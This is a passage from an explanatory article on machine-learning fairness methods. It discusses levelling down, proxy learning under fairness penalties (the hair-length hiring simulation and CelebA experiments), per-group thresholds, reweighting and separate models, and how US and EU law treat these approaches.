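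Their explanation is that a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so both groups have almost no training errors and a penalty on the difference in error rates has little to correct. The gap appears on new images because the network generalizes less well for one group. A method can narrow that gap by making the network worse, since even random guessing gives equal error rates. This analysis applies only to criteria that a perfect predictor satisfies, which excludes demographic parity when base rates differ.

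They recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. In one test, adding synthetic training images raised that accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% but widened the gap in true positive rates from 23.2 to 25.0 points. In another, they divided people by both sex and the label to be predicted, then added synthetic images for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

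*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in medical imaging. On photographs of skin lesions, a method that removes sensitive information from the representation reduced the difference in AUC between the sexes from 0.028 to 0.008, but it did so by lowering the AUC for both, from 0.855 to 0.825 for the better-served sex and from 0.828 to 0.818 for the other. In glaucoma detection, by contrast, adversarial training narrowed the gap while raising the AUC of the worse-served sex from 0.805 to 0.818, so levelling down is not inevitable.

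A loss to an advantaged group can still be justified. When an employer has a fixed number of jobs, a job that one applicant loses goes to another, and the first applicant may have had an unfair advantage. By contrast, a missed diagnosis in one group does not help the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that some such losses can be justified, but find that researchers seldom measure or report what they would need to justify them.

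They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equality. If the clinic required code M to find at least 80% of ill people in each group, it would have to find 40 more ill people in group 1 but would not have to change anything for group 2. But a minimum true positive rate is not enough by itself, because the clinic could meet it by flagging a random 40% of the people in group 1 whose digit is 0, which would cause 280 false alarms.

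### Unequal treatment without the attribute

Many engineers use the sensitive attribute in training but withhold it when the model makes decisions, hoping to equalize outcomes between groups while treating individuals alike. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines this approach by simulating an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women had longer hair.

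A model trained to equalize hiring rates learned to reward long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would almost certainly have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less. (The formulas printed in the paper give longer hair to the more experienced group, contrary to its description, but the model could exploit hair length either way.)

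A repeat of the test used data from about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so discrimination was simulated by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. An ordinary model then admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the constrained model raised this to at most 77.6%. The constraint changed the decisions for 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled those of men.

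Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, warn that such methods may amplify the injustices they are meant to correct. One reason is that the methods reward engineers for adding features that predict group membership but are unrelated to the outcome.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found the same behaviour in deep networks. They trained networks on CelebA with a penalty on the parity gap, using 72 pairs of target and protected attributes and 12 penalty strengths. In 71 of the pairs, a probe tended to recover the protected attribute more accurately as the penalty grew stronger, because the networks reduced the gap by learning to distinguish the groups.

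To see how the networks used this information, the team trained another network with two outputs, f(x) for the target and g(x) for the protected attribute, and combined them:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁·g(x) + a₂

This formula adds a bonus or penalty based on a person's apparent group. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, its decisions matched those of a penalized network about as closely as did those of a second penalized network trained from a different random start.

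The team then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other group. In the task of predicting whether someone was labelled attractive, this changed the decision for up to 30% of people, compared with about 7% when the team only retrained the network. In smile detection, where the penalty had narrowed the parity gap only from 0.15 to 0.10, few decisions changed. The test is indirect because it changes the reconstruction, not the penalized network.

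Lohaus and colleagues did not test invariant representations. They do not expect the same result for them, at least in the final layer, where the group should no longer be visible, but they leave open whether earlier layers separate the groups. Petersen and colleagues argue that the unequal treatment can take place in the encoder. Code M, for example, compensates for the difference in illness by flagging healthy people only in group 2. A vendor who receives only the finished digit cannot see this.

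### Using the attribute openly

Lipton and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each group instead. Their procedure starts from the most accurate decisions and, within each group, first changes the ones nearest the threshold, because changing those reduces accuracy the least.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is provably at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same acceptance rate in each group, provided that the estimated chances are correct. In the admissions test, separate thresholds made women's admission rate nearly equal to men's, and accuracy was less than 1% lower than with the group-blind method. Separate thresholds also keep the order of candidates within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman with longer hair. An engineer can add a rule that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision.

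The decision-maker has to know each applicant's group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) states this assumption for Hardt and colleagues' method. Lohaus and colleagues' two-output network avoids this requirement by predicting the group from the input. On CelebA it predicted sex correctly about 98% of the time, but anyone it misclassifies gets the adjustment meant for the other group.

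Reweighting needs to know each person's group only during training. It gives more weight to people from groups that are scarce or badly served, and the trained model processes everyone's inputs the same way. It doesn't guarantee any of the fairness criteria, and its results vary. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss raised the AUC for both sexes on skin lesions, but lowered the AUC of the worst-served age group from 0.751 to 0.745.

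Training a separate model for each group makes the most use of the attribute. Rather than removing the attribute, Tan and colleagues train the encoder to make the groups easier to tell apart, then fit a classifier for each group. A group gets its own model only if that model does at least as well on validation data as the ordinary shared one. Across three medical datasets, this method improved the average AUC of the worst-served group in every comparison. Simply adding separate classifiers to a shared encoder worked well for glaucoma, where the groups were balanced, but did worse than the shared model on skin lesions, where the groups were imbalanced.

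One version of their method also minimizes the gap between groups, which brings back a mild form of levelling down. In glaucoma detection, it often kept the shared model for the better-served sex even though a better one was available. That group's average AUC was 0.829 instead of 0.835, and the other group gained nothing. The method is meant to harm no group, but this assumes that new patients resemble the validation patients, and Tan and colleagues warn that it may fail if the population shifts.

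| Method | Group known in training | Group known at decision time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant representation | Yes | Usually not | The encoder may infer the group and compensate out of sight |
| Separate thresholds | Yes, to set them | Yes | People with the same score get different decisions |
| Two-output network | Yes | No, the network guesses it | Wrong guesses lead to wrong adjustments |
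| Reweighting | Yes | No | No guarantee of any fairness criterion |
| Separate models | Yes | Yes | Small groups may provide too little data |

### What the law allows

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, including by deliberately using a proxy for it. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both in employment, and a 1991 amendment forbids using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The amendment therefore rules out the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues favour, at least for such tests, even when an employer wants to help a disadvantaged group.

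Lohaus and colleagues argue that group-blind training is often not a lawful substitute, because courts look at a system's systematic behavior, and their penalized networks behaved like a model that adjusts scores by apparent sex. This is their reading of the law, not a court ruling. They want legislators to permit such methods explicitly. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so employers have less reason to fear federal action over it. The order did not amend Title VII, so workers can still sue under the statute.

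In the European Union, the first obstacle is often obtaining data on the sensitive attribute. Data protection law restricts how organizations process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

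The 2024 rule is better suited to reweighting, audits and training an invariant encoder than to separate thresholds by ethnicity, because those thresholds require the attribute for every new decision. Anti-discrimination law, not this rule, determines whether treating groups differently is lawful. According to Lohaus and colleagues, the law leaves more room in the EU than in the United States to correct indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.
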